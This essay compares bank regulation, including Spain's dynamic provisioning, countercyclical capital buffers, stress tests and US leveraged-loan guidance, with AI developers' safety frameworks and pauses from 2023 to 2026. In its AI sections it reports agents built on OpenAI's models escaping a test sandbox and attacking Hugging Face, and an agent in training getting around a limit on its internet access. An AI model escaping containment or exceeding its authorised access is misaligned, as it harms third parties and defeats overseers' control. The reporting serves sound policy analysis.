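The benefits came after 2008, when firms found it much harder to switch banks. In the published version, *Macroprudential policy, countercyclical bank capital buffers and credit supply* (2017), Jiménez, Ongena, Peydró and Saurina estimate that an extra percentage point of reserves raised credit to firms by 9 percentage points, employment by 6 points and firms' chance of survival by 1 point. That is a large increase in reserves, since Spanish banks' general reserves averaged only about 1.1 per cent of the loans they covered at the end of 2007. The employment estimate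 is uncertain, because it was 2.7 points in a 2015 draft. Both versions find that the reserves supported firms in the crisis, but neither gives much reason to think they restrained the boom.

### Why the reserves fell short

The general reserves peaked in 2007, just before the crisis. The table uses Trucharte and Saurina's figures for all Spanish deposit-taking banks.

| End of year | General reserves (€ billion) | Specific provisions held (€ billion) |
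|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 14.9 | 3.9 |
| 2007 | 25.8 | 7.1 |
| 2009 | 10.4 | 38.6 |
| 2011 | 4.9 | 73.1 |
| 2012 | 3.3 | 120.4 |

Between 2007 and 2012, specific provisions rose by €113 billion, and banks covered about a fifth of the increase by drawing €22.5 billion from their general reserves. They had used most of that money by the end of 2009, but the largest yearly rise in specific provisions, €47 billion, came in 2012.

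The formula was designed to cover only average losses, estimated from a single cycle. Herring points out that an estimate from one observation has a very large margin of error, and in this case the observation was too mild. Spanish output fell by about 2 per cent in the recession of the early 1990s, but by 4.6 per cent between mid-2008 and the end of 2009, and a second recession followed. Herring thinks the reserves reduced the damage but could never have covered losses on that scale. He finds it highly implausible that they made matters worse by making investors overconfident, as some observers suggested.

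The authorities also loosened the rule in the middle of the boom. Spanish banks had complained that it put them at a disadvantage against European competitors, and international accounting bodies objected that it smoothed profits and hid banks' true condition. By 2004 the reserves looked excessive because there were hardly any bad loans. A reform agreed that year merged the general reserves and lowered the limit on them to 125 per cent of α times a bank's loans. The maximum was 2.25 for every 100 lent to small businesses, and 0.75 for every 100 lent in mortgages of less than 80 per cent of a home's value. By the end of 2012, banks' total provisions had reached 5.1 per cent of their loans and similar exposures.

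Credit growth then accelerated to nearly 25 per cent a year in 2006. The reform probably caused little of this, given how easily firms had found other lenders in 2000, but it left banks with thinner reserves when the boom ended. Fernández de Lis and García-Herrero think the authorities would probably not have made the change if they had known how large a shock was coming. Officials had designed the rule to counter optimism, but after four good years they had come to think it too cautious.

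A larger reserve would have been expensive, since the general provisions already took 15 to 20 per cent of banks' pre-provision profits in the boom years. The banks that eventually needed state capital had built up €7 billion of general reserves, and Trucharte and Saurina calculate that this reduced the amount the state had to inject by the same sum. Both work for Banco de España, which designed the rule. But the central bank also concluded that the provisions were too low for all banks to cope with the losses after 2008, according to Central Banking's *Bank of Spain was one of toughest pre-crisis regulators, report argues*.

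Spain could try the experiment only because its central bank also set banks' accounting rules. International harmonisation of accounting has since ended it. The standards that replaced it also require provisions for expected losses, and Herring sees the Spanish idea in them. But they rely on each bank's own forecasts, so if those forecasts become too optimistic in a boom, the bank's provisions will be too low.

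### The countercyclical capital buffer

Basel III, the international agreement on bank capital that followed the 2008 crisis, applied a similar idea to equity. Its countercyclical capital buffer is an extra requirement, usually up to 2.5 per cent of a bank's risk-weighted assets, which national authorities raise in a boom and cut in a downturn. Trucharte and Saurina calculate that Spain's general reserves peaked at about 1.5 per cent on a similar measure.

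Suppose a bank has 10 of equity and 100 of loans, and must hold equity equal to 8 per cent of its loans, plus a buffer of 2 per cent. If it loses 2, its remaining 8 of equity supports only 80 of loans, so it has to cut lending by a fifth or find new shareholders. If the authorities release the buffer, the same 8 supports all 100.

Unlike the Spanish formula, the buffer depends on a decision by the authorities. Under the Basel rules, their guide is how far the ratio of credit to national output has risen above its long-run trend, but they may disregard it. A rise normally takes effect a year after they announce it, while a cut applies at once. Before the pandemic, Norway, Sweden, Britain and Hong Kong were among those that had raised the buffer, while the United States and Spain never had.

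| Buffer rate | Start of 2020 | After the cuts of March 2020 | Start of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 2.5% | 1% | 2.5% |
| Sweden | 2.5% | 0% | 2% |
| Hong Kong | 2% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Britain | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| Spain | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |
| United States | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The Bank of England said its cut would support up to £190 billion of lending to businesses. That figure was the additional lending that banks' capital could support, and doesn't show how much lending the cut caused. Governments were also guaranteeing business loans and paying workers' wages, and central banks were lending cheaply. As a result, few borrowers defaulted, and banks needed the released capital much less than they would have after a property crash. The episode showed that authorities could release a buffer within days, but it was a poor test of whether the buffer helps when a credit boom collapses.

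Countries that had waited for clear signs of a boom had no buffer to release in 2020. Some authorities have therefore decided to require one in ordinary times. Britain aims for 2 per cent when risks are neither high nor low, and Spain plans to reach 1 per cent in October 2026. This is a sensible response to supervisors' myopia, because they no longer have to recognise a boom and persuade others that it is dangerous before requiring a buffer.

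A capital buffer protects a bank only to the extent that its reported capital can absorb losses. When American regulators raised capital requirements in 1985, many banks sold their headquarters buildings. The sales turned old gains in property values into accounting profits, which raised the banks' reported capital but left them no better able to bear losses.

### Stress tests

In a stress test, supervisors describe a severe recession, with figures for unemployment, house prices and so on, and work out whether each bank would have enough capital left at the end. Since the 2008 crisis, American and European supervisors have run such tests regularly. Banks ran their own before 2007 but had little incentive to make them severe.

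When a supervisor prescribes the scenario for a stress test, a bank's estimate of the disaster's probability doesn't affect the result. The example bank could satisfy an ordinary capital rule by giving a property crash a low enough probability, but it fails a test that assumes the crash, even if its managers think the chance is zero. The managers can still underestimate how much the bank would lose. The Federal Reserve addresses this by estimating banks' losses with its own models, whereas European banks produce their own figures under common constraints and supervisors then challenge them.

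Herring sees other advantages in stress tests. Supervisors can aim a test at a danger that has only recently appeared, which a formula based on the last cycle can't do. Publishing the results lets outsiders judge the supervisors as well as the banks. But the tests don't easily account for how banks' reactions worsen a shock, and they usually leave out other lenders. They also don't free up any capital once the shock arrives, so a bank that passed may still have to cut its lending to stay above the minimum.

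The scenario in a stress test also has to be severe enough, and supervisors who share the general optimism may choose one that is too mild. In July 2010, European authorities published the results of a joint stress test, which helped to calm markets. Ireland's two largest banks passed. By that autumn, the worsening condition of Irish banks and its cost to the state had forced Ireland to apply for international financial support.

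A good stress-test scenario can become less useful as banks learn what to expect. If every test features a crash in house prices, banks can move towards risks that the test barely covers. Banks also benefit from easier tests, because the results affect how much equity they need. American banking groups sued the Federal Reserve over its tests in December 2024, and in 2025 the Fed proposed to publish its models, invite comments on its scenarios and average results over two years. The banks' complaint was reasonable, because their requirements changed from year to year based on models they couldn't examine. But a bank that knows the model can choose loans on which the model underestimates losses, and averaging slows the rise in a bank's requirement after a bad result.

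### American guidance on leveraged loans

In March 2013 the three main American bank regulators issued guidance on leveraged loans, which are loans to companies that already have a lot of debt. The terms of these loans had become very easy before 2007. The regulators told banks to check that borrowers could pay down their debt from their earnings within a reasonable time. They also said that debt of more than six times a company's yearly earnings, before interest, tax and similar charges, would raise concerns in most industries. They were trying to set lending standards directly, regardless of what banks believed about the risk or what their competitors offered.

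Kim, Plosser and Santos, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that the guidance had little effect until regulators clarified it in November 2014. Large, closely supervised banks then cut their leveraged lending, and non-banks took over much of the business. The non-banks' standards did not seem looser than the banks'. But non-banks borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to fund the new loans, so some of the risk may have returned to the banks.

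Moving risky loans out of banks can still make the financial system safer. If a fund's investors have agreed to leave their money in for years, the fund can take large losses without causing a run or costing the deposit insurer anything. Whether the guidance reduced risk to the system therefore depends on how the new lenders financed themselves.

The FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew the guidance on 5 December 2025. In its bulletin *Leveraged Lending* (2025), the OCC confirmed the withdrawal and told banks to follow "general principles for safe and sound lending" instead. The third regulator, the Federal Reserve, had not withdrawn its version at the time, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's note *Leveraged Lending Guidance Withdrawn by OCC and FDIC* (2025), which called the withdrawal a welcome relief for banks.

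Orrick's *OCC and FDIC rescind old guidance and provide eight lending points* (2025) reports that the regulators called the guidance "overly restrictive" and gave as one reason for withdrawing it that it had contributed to banks' loss of market share to lenders outside regulatory oversight. This is a fair criticism of a rule that covers only some competitors, but the regulators could also have answered it by extending the rule to the others, if they had had the power to do so. Withdrawing the guidance lets banks compete again on the terms that worried regulators in 2013, and the regulators withdrew it less than three months after Tricolor and First Brands failed.

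The guidance was also easy to remove. American Banker's *OCC, FDIC scrap 2013 post-crisis leveraged-loan guidance* reports that regulators had never formally submitted it to Congress, although the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, had decided it counted as a rule. The regulators may still issue a revised version.

### Covering every competitor and outlasting the boom

In both Spain and the United States, borrowers found other lenders when some banks became stricter. A rule that covers only some lenders can still make those lenders safer, as the Spanish reserves did, but it does much less to restrain total lending. It also gives the lenders it covers a reason to campaign against it.

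Guttentag and Herring warned in 1986 that American supervisors couldn't set capital standards far above foreign ones without crippling their own banks' ability to compete. The countercyclical buffer partly solves this problem. When a country raises its buffer, foreign banks normally have to hold the extra capital against their loans there too, so domestic banks can't complain, as Spain's did, that the rule favours foreigners. But the buffer doesn't apply to private credit funds, and Herring thinks provisioning for losses over the whole cycle would be very difficult to apply even if regulators controlled non-banks' accounts. Limits on the loan itself, such as some Asian countries' caps on mortgages relative to house values, could be easier to apply to every lender.

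An automatic rule also needs protection from the people who can rewrite it. Spain's formula spared supervisors from arguing with each bank every year, but banks and accountants could still argue against the formula itself, and they succeeded when defaults were lowest. Such a rule looks most wasteful just before it is needed. Putting the rule into legislation or an international agreement would make it harder to weaken, but also harder to correct if it was wrong.

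### When judgement works better

A formula can respond only to the conditions its designers included, so regulators sometimes have to use judgement as well. The pandemic was not the end of a credit boom, and authorities cut the countercyclical buffer in March 2020 before banks began to record losses. A rule like Spain's would have released nothing until they did. Spain's authorities also had to adjust their own rule in late 2008. They cut the minimum reserve from 33 to 10 per cent of the losses they thought were latent in banks' loans, because the old minimum would have stopped banks from using much of the reserves they had built up. Jiménez and colleagues find that the banks that gained most from this change cut their lending to firms by less.

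Fernández de Lis and García-Herrero argue that rules are better than discretion when people doubt that officials will keep their promises. Such doubt is reasonable in a boom, when officials have strong reasons to put off unpopular restrictions. In a crisis, nobody needs to persuade them to relax a requirement, so a binding rule is less useful. This favours an automatic rule for building up reserves and more discretion over when to release them.

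Supervisors' judgement also has limits in a crisis. With hindsight, Spanish supervisors should have kept more of the reserve for 2012. But in 2011 Banco de España forecast that output would grow by 1.5 per cent the following year, but it fell by 2.9 per cent. Officials free to decide would therefore probably have let banks draw down the reserve anyway.

Herring has a more basic doubt about releasing buffers. He expects investors to react badly when a bank reduces its protection just as losses become more likely, and they may see official permission to do so as an act of desperation. When some large American banks returned to profit after the crisis by reversing earlier provisions, investors largely ignored the gains. Herring wonders whether they would have trusted a published formula more, but he found no evidence on how markets reacted as Spain's reserves ran down.

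The Spanish evidence partly supports his doubt. Fernández de Lis and García-Herrero report that investors demanded more capital from Spanish banks as funding became scarce, which limited how far the reserves could support lending. In the loan records, banks with many bad loans responded less to the lower floor, possibly because investors already required more capital than regulators did. Among the banks that did respond, small and weakly capitalised firms gained most, which Jiménez and colleagues say is consistent with banks gambling on their own recovery. Releasing a buffer therefore seems to work best for banks that investors still trust, and a bank is more likely to keep that trust if it entered the crisis with plenty of capital.

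## AI developers' safety commitments and risk estimates, 2023 to 2026

Governments write most of the rules that restrain banks, but the companies developing the most capable AI systems have largely written their own. A safety framework is a published policy in which a developer says what safeguards it will apply if its models have certain dangerous abilities. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026).

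Most frameworks rely on if-then commitments. The developer tests a new model for a dangerous ability, such as helping someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. If the model reaches a set threshold, the developer must apply stricter safeguards before releasing it. Some safeguards block harmful requests, and others protect the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because a thief who copied them could run the model without restrictions.

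Like the example bank, a developer may become less careful because its risk estimate falls, it tolerates more risk, or it enforces its policy less strictly. Changes to the written rules are easy to trace, but there is much less evidence of what developers believe.

### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

OpenAI rewrote its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. Under the new version, a model has High capability if it could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical capability if it could create a new kind of threat. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development. A group of internal safety leaders reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the decision.

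The new version allows OpenAI to require weaker safeguards if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI first has to confirm rigorously that this has happened. It may then adjust its requirements only if:

- it judges that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

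OpenAI's reason is that a careless rival would raise the risk to the world whatever OpenAI did, so OpenAI's own safeguards would achieve less. Suppose 100 people try to misuse OpenAI's model, and everyone it blocks then tries an equally capable rival model. If OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 per cent of them and the rival's stop 10 per cent, about 91 people get help from one model or the other. If OpenAI relaxes its safeguards until they stop only 60 per cent, that number rises only to 94. But if the rival stops half of those who try, the same relaxation raises the number from about 53 to 70. The argument therefore works only when the rival's safeguards are very weak.

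It works less well for a model that does harm without anyone asking it to. A dangerous model at a rival company doesn't make one at OpenAI any less dangerous, so the two risks add up.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause was among the parts of the new framework that drew criticism. OpenAI says it keeps its safeguards stronger than the other developer's to avoid a race to the bottom. But the careless rival's safeguards set this minimum. If the rival loosens them again, OpenAI may again loosen its own, provided that they remain stronger than the rival's and OpenAI judges the added risk to be small.

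Other changes loosened some commitments and tightened others. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company would now handle the risk of AI persuasion, such as political manipulation, outside the framework. OpenAI also introduced reports on how well its safeguards work. A commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new version clearer and much better on the danger of models misbehaving inside the company. But it objected that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI didn't state how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

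In 2025 OpenAI had no Critical models and expected to update its safety framework again before it had one. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, August 2026) reported that the update was under way after OpenAI's Astra model neared the Critical threshold for hacking. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached that threshold. A developer that writes its rules this late already knows what resources they will require. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20 per cent extra computing.

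### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's original policy made a stronger promise, which applied regardless of what other developers did. PC Gamer quotes the company's commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't keep up with the necessary safety procedures.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended that general promise. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations alone. It still promises to delay in some situations, which depend on a "highly capable" model. For now, this means a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into a single year.

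| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that it has contained the risk | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay until it can |
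| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these commitments requires a delay in a close race with even one careless competitor. A careful developer would lose the most by waiting in that situation, and the original promise would have been most useful there. By July 2026, Anthropic had added to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4) that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. This statement of intent leaves the decision to Anthropic.

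Anthropic's main reason for loosening its rule is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. It loosened the rule before it had to choose between keeping it and falling behind, because it expected competition to make the rule too burdensome.

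Anthropic also gave three more specific reasons:

- Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had passed a threshold, which weakened the case for other developers and governments to act.
- Governments had moved slowly on AI safety and were giving priority to competitiveness and growth.
- One company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. For example, the research organisation RAND judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

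Anthropic could have kept the pledge by defining the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but it said this would have undermined the policy's intended spirit. Outsiders can at least notice an openly weaker promise more easily than a strong promise with an easy test.

Anthropic told Business Insider that its decision to loosen its safety standard reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. It did not justify the change by saying that AI had become less dangerous. If Anthropic's account is accurate, this is a clear case of competitive erosion, because the company loosened its standard while still expecting serious danger.

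Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers think Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic had always called the policy a living document, and its board could approve changes. But a pledge that a company can withdraw before it becomes burdensome to keep gives rivals and the public little assurance.

Anthropic's argument also assumes that rivals would keep going if it stopped. The policy allows for the possibility that they would stop too, since Anthropic promises in it to match careful competitors. But if each developer waits for proof that the others are careful, they may all continue even though each would prefer that everyone slowed down.

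### Smaller changes and shorter tests

Between these large revisions, Anthropic made smaller changes that loosened its policy in some ways and tightened it in others. The table is based on Anthropic's version history and the changelogs in the policy.

| Version | Looser | Tighter |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full tests at least every six months instead of every three; an early level of ability to replicate independently no longer triggers stricter safeguards automatically | Anthropic has to argue that a model is well short of a threshold, instead of relying on preset tests |
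| 2.1, March 2025 | | New threshold for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes |
| 2.2, May 2025 | The security standard no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No general pledge to pause | Regular Risk Reports on all publicly released models |
| 3.2, April 2026 | | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors, can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
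| 3.4, July 2026 | Anthropic has to show completely unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance | |

Most of the looser rules cover what Anthropic must do before proceeding with a model, while several of the tighter ones cover what it must explain or disclose. More disclosure can help outsiders object to a release, but it doesn't prevent one.

Anthropic adopted two of the looser rules just as the old ones began to constrain it. In 2024 it finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, then doubled the interval to six months. The delay was trivial, and the company's explanation that frequent deadlines had led to rushed work is plausible. In May 2025, the month it first applied its stricter security standard to a model, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard covers. The new wording may have been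 more realistic. But if a company often decides that its rules are unrealistic just before they become burdensome, it will end up with weaker rules, even if each change is reasonable.

Testing can also weaken without any change in the written rules. Citing unnamed people familiar with the tests, the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that testers had six months with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, but that some had less than a week with its o3 model.

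OpenAI had automated many of its tests, partly because it was now improving its models more often, so less time did not necessarily mean less testing. But OpenAI also treats any single round of tests as showing only the minimum that a model can do, since users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. Even with automated tests that can quickly check for known dangers, testers need time to find unexpected ones.

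In August 2026, OpenAI disputed a Financial Times report that it had disbanded its preparedness team in July, saying that the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The strength of a safety framework depends on having enough staff to carry it out, but outsiders can't easily settle a dispute like this one.

### Whether risk estimates have fallen

The ideal way to find out whether developers have become myopic would be to ask the same people the same question about the same danger every year, but no developer has published such a series of answers. Developers assess new models each time and sometimes change what they measure.

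Anthropic's stated risk rating is the nearest thing to a repeated measure of risk estimates. It rose from "very low" for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 to "low" for Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Two ratings of different models are weak evidence of a trend, and neither phrase has a fixed probability. The rise is also weak evidence against disaster myopia, because it followed a summer of alarming incidents, and the theory predicts that estimates rise after such incidents.

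Other statements by Anthropic show growing concern, or at least growing uncertainty. Its models now pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, though the results don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they end.

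In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. It added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its safety policy replaced the threshold with a more demanding one for AI research and a separate one for models that could carry out serious sabotage. The change may have been justified, but it means that nobody can track whether later models cross the original threshold.

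In April Anthropic clarified the new threshold too, explaining that it meant a doubling in the pace of overall AI progress, and that doubling its researchers' productivity would not be enough. In November METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers thought AI was responsible for much of the increase. Their estimate covered a narrower set of abilities than Anthropic's threshold does, and compared the pace of progress with the previous year's instead of that of 2018 to 2024. Whether a model has crossed the threshold can therefore depend heavily on how Anthropic chooses to measure progress.

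The question in surveys of AI researchers has been more consistent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the third in a series of surveys in which researchers who had published at leading conferences estimated how likely various long-run effects of advanced AI were. The median estimate for an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, was 5 per cent in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

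The researchers' median estimate therefore didn't fall during seven years of rapid progress without a catastrophe. This is some evidence, though not strong, against disaster myopia among them. Most of the researchers contacted didn't reply, and the group that did changed from survey to survey. People also tend to choose round numbers, so a median of 5 per cent can stay the same while many individual opinions change. Most importantly, few of the respondents decide when a leading company releases a model.

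### What company documents can't show

A risk report contains what a company is willing to defend in public, which may differ from what its staff believe. At Anthropic, employees draft the report. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve it, and they also make the final decision about releasing the model. They have a commercial reason to describe the risk as acceptable. But a developer might also exaggerate the danger, to make its technology seem powerful or to encourage regulation that smaller rivals would struggle to meet, so the direction of any bias is unclear.

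People inside an AI company may disagree about the danger, as they did at Citigroup, and a published rating won't show that. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously, but this doesn't help an employee who thinks the company is taking too much risk even though it follows every rule.

Developers can't rate a risk they never thought of. If they have disaster myopia, their reports may omit the neglected risk altogether. The changes they make after an incident can therefore be better evidence of their earlier beliefs than their ratings are.

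In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, agents built on OpenAI's models escaped their sandbox, an environment isolated from other computers, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published that November, that the incident showed why it "should not rely on sandboxing alone". OpenAI now trains its most capable models without live internet access and monitors every internal use in which they can operate tools.

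These precautions were available before July. OpenAI may have underestimated the chance of an escape, or it may have known the danger and thought the precautions cost too much. Its later explanation suggests that it relied too heavily on isolation, but a company would rather admit a technical misjudgement than a decision to save money. Internal forecasts from before July would be much better evidence.

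Outside investigators can get closer to those beliefs. Anthropic invited METR's researchers to examine internal data and interview staff for their November estimate, which concerned the speed of development. A similar arrangement could record what staff expect to go wrong before anyone knows the outcome. Anthropic also says it will choose outside reviewers of its Risk Reports who have no financial interest in the company. However, it has to obtain a full outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, or when its Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one.

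### Restraint during the race

OpenAI and Anthropic both said they paused some AI training in 2026, although the market was highly competitive. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. At the end of the month, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

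These pauses followed incidents at both companies and were short. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after restarting its largest run. The pauses show that developers would accept some delay to fix a problem that had already appeared, but not whether they would give up a major release because of a danger nobody had yet seen.

In late September 2026, after an agent in training got around a limit on its internet access, OpenAI paused further training and tool use for its most capable models. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In November OpenAI cited the model as an example of holding back a release when it needed more time to meet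 its safety standards. The company now requires safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough for its next stage, and has acknowledged that its new requirements slow releases.

This is stronger evidence of restraint, because OpenAI gave up a planned product while rivals were selling theirs. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote in a 30 November essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, that the September pause had put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. They had an obvious interest in saying so, and outsiders can't check the claim. Releasing an unreliable agent could also have lost OpenAI customers, so some of the restraint may have been in its commercial interest.

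Pressure from employees and the public may also have contributed to OpenAI's more cautious position. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) linked that position to resignations and public warnings by former researchers, as well as to the security incidents. OpenAI was also so short of computing capacity in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. Pausing a training run can free some capacity for existing customers, so a company may give up less by pausing than it appears to.

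By then developers were discussing whether to slow down together. Siddiqui reports that at a staff meeting Altman raised the idea of a coordinated voluntary pause, though agreement with competitors looked difficult. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed employee-level access for independent evaluators, coordination between governments and industry, and international cooperation.

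Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the essay, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. Critics worried that tighter regulation could restrict competition and give established companies more influence over the industry's standards. Anthropic committed to using the independent evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Competition can therefore sometimes spread a safeguard, at least when it is much less burdensome than a long delay.

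Anthropic made a larger concession on 30 November, when Amodei announced that it would delay pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January, and longer if he wasn't satisfied with progress on safety. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said that no specific incident had prompted the decision. The delay is therefore the best example of a developer slowing down before a particular failure forced it to, although it followed months of failures across the industry.

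The delay is at least six weeks. Amodei called this substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is almost a quarter of a six-month lead. He also wrote that stopping AI development altogether was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's share price rose by 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, eleven days after the company first sold shares to the public. However, one day's trading can't show how investors would react to a delay of a year.

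In his second essay, Amodei proposed a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build its successors. Anthropic has started a voluntary wait of 14 days. It may lengthen the wait as it gains experience, and a first trial is often shorter than the final rule. But Amodei argues that voluntary action by individual companies is not enough, and the shorter wait is consistent with a developer that recognizes the danger but won't wait much longer than its rivals.

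## Where the comparison between banks and AI developers holds and where it fails

Writers who compare AI developers with banks mostly discuss who would pay for a collapse, or how trouble at one company could spread to others. In *We may face another 'too big to fail' scenario* (West Hawaii Today, 2024), the law professor Kevin Frazier described an American bank that began to chase profits in the mid-1970s, became the country's largest commercial and industrial lender, and then suffered a run that cost regulators billions of dollars. He argued that AI companies were taking similar gambles, and that the public would probably have to rescue the risk takers again if one of these companies ran out of money or its models proved badly flawed.

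Others have compared AI with the 2008 financial crisis. *the rhetoric of ruin* (2026), a blog post, applies to AI leaders Rob Reid's remark in a TED talk that financiers had inflicted massive risks on everyone else and kept the gains. An article on interest.co.nz compares how concentrated the two industries are. Before 2008, people assumed that the financial system's risks were spread across many institutions, but a few hidden connections could bring down the whole system. The article reports that three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) control about 88 per cent of the AI market.

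Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) makes the most detailed comparison. Mehta calls the problem of governing advanced AI "structurally analogous" to the one bank regulators faced before 2008, and sees two gaps in both. Somebody may discover a danger without anyone acting on it, and a regulator who checks each bank or model separately may miss risks that build up across the industry. A trick that defeats one AI company's safeguards may also work on its rivals' models, much as one property crash hits many banks.

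None of these arguments depends on developers underestimating the danger, because a company could estimate it correctly and still leave the public to bear the losses. Whether the comparison also holds for beliefs about risk is a separate question.

### Safe releases and calm years

A developer that has released a series of models without a catastrophe is somewhat like a bank that has had a run of calm years. If its staff reason like the Bayesian lender and assume that every release carries the same risk, 25 releases without a catastrophe will lower their estimate of the chance of one from 4 to 2 per cent per release.

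But each model can do things that the last one couldn't. If the evidence from old releases loses half its value every time a new model comes out, those 25 safe releases count as only about two, and the estimate should fall only to 1/27, or 3.7 per cent. This also assumes that new models are no more dangerous on average. If abilities are improving faster than safeguards, the right estimate may rise even while every release is safe.

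Banks make a mistake when they judge their current loans by the record of safer ones. A similar mistake in AI, judging a more capable model by the record of a less capable one, is worse. A model that can't carry out a serious cyberattack won't do so, however carelessly its developer guards it, so its clean record is almost no evidence about a successor that can.

Smaller incidents are also more alarming in AI than in banking. Ordinary defaults don't remind a banker of a property crash. But Zvi writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that many people grew far more alarmed after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The availability heuristic predicts this reaction. If such incidents keep happening every few months, people won't have time to forget the danger.

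Incidents may also reassure people if each one ends with limited damage. Citibank's small, regular losses on foreign loans in the 1970s made those loans look safe. An incident also mostly reminds people of similar dangers. Someone who has just watched agents escape from a sandbox may worry more about escapes, but not about a model helping somebody make a biological weapon any more than they did before.

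AI developers could come to underestimate catastrophes in the way Guttentag and Herring described, but 2026 was a poor year to look for evidence of this. Two or three years of more capable models without alarming incidents would be a much better test.

### A race in which only the winner's safety counts

Competition can make AI more dangerous even if nobody misjudges the odds. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins.

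The winner's safety is the probability that its AI works as intended. If safety is 0.7, there is a 30 per cent chance of a disaster that leaves every team with nothing. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and each of the others gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

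Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is 0.3 ahead, and e is 0.5. The leader then chooses a safety level of 0.6. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its safety to just under 0.3, and would get about 0.3 on average. If it lets the leader win, it has a 60 per cent chance of getting 0.5, which also averages 0.3. It therefore gains nothing by overtaking, but the world still faces a 40 per cent chance of disaster. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster doubles to 80 per cent.

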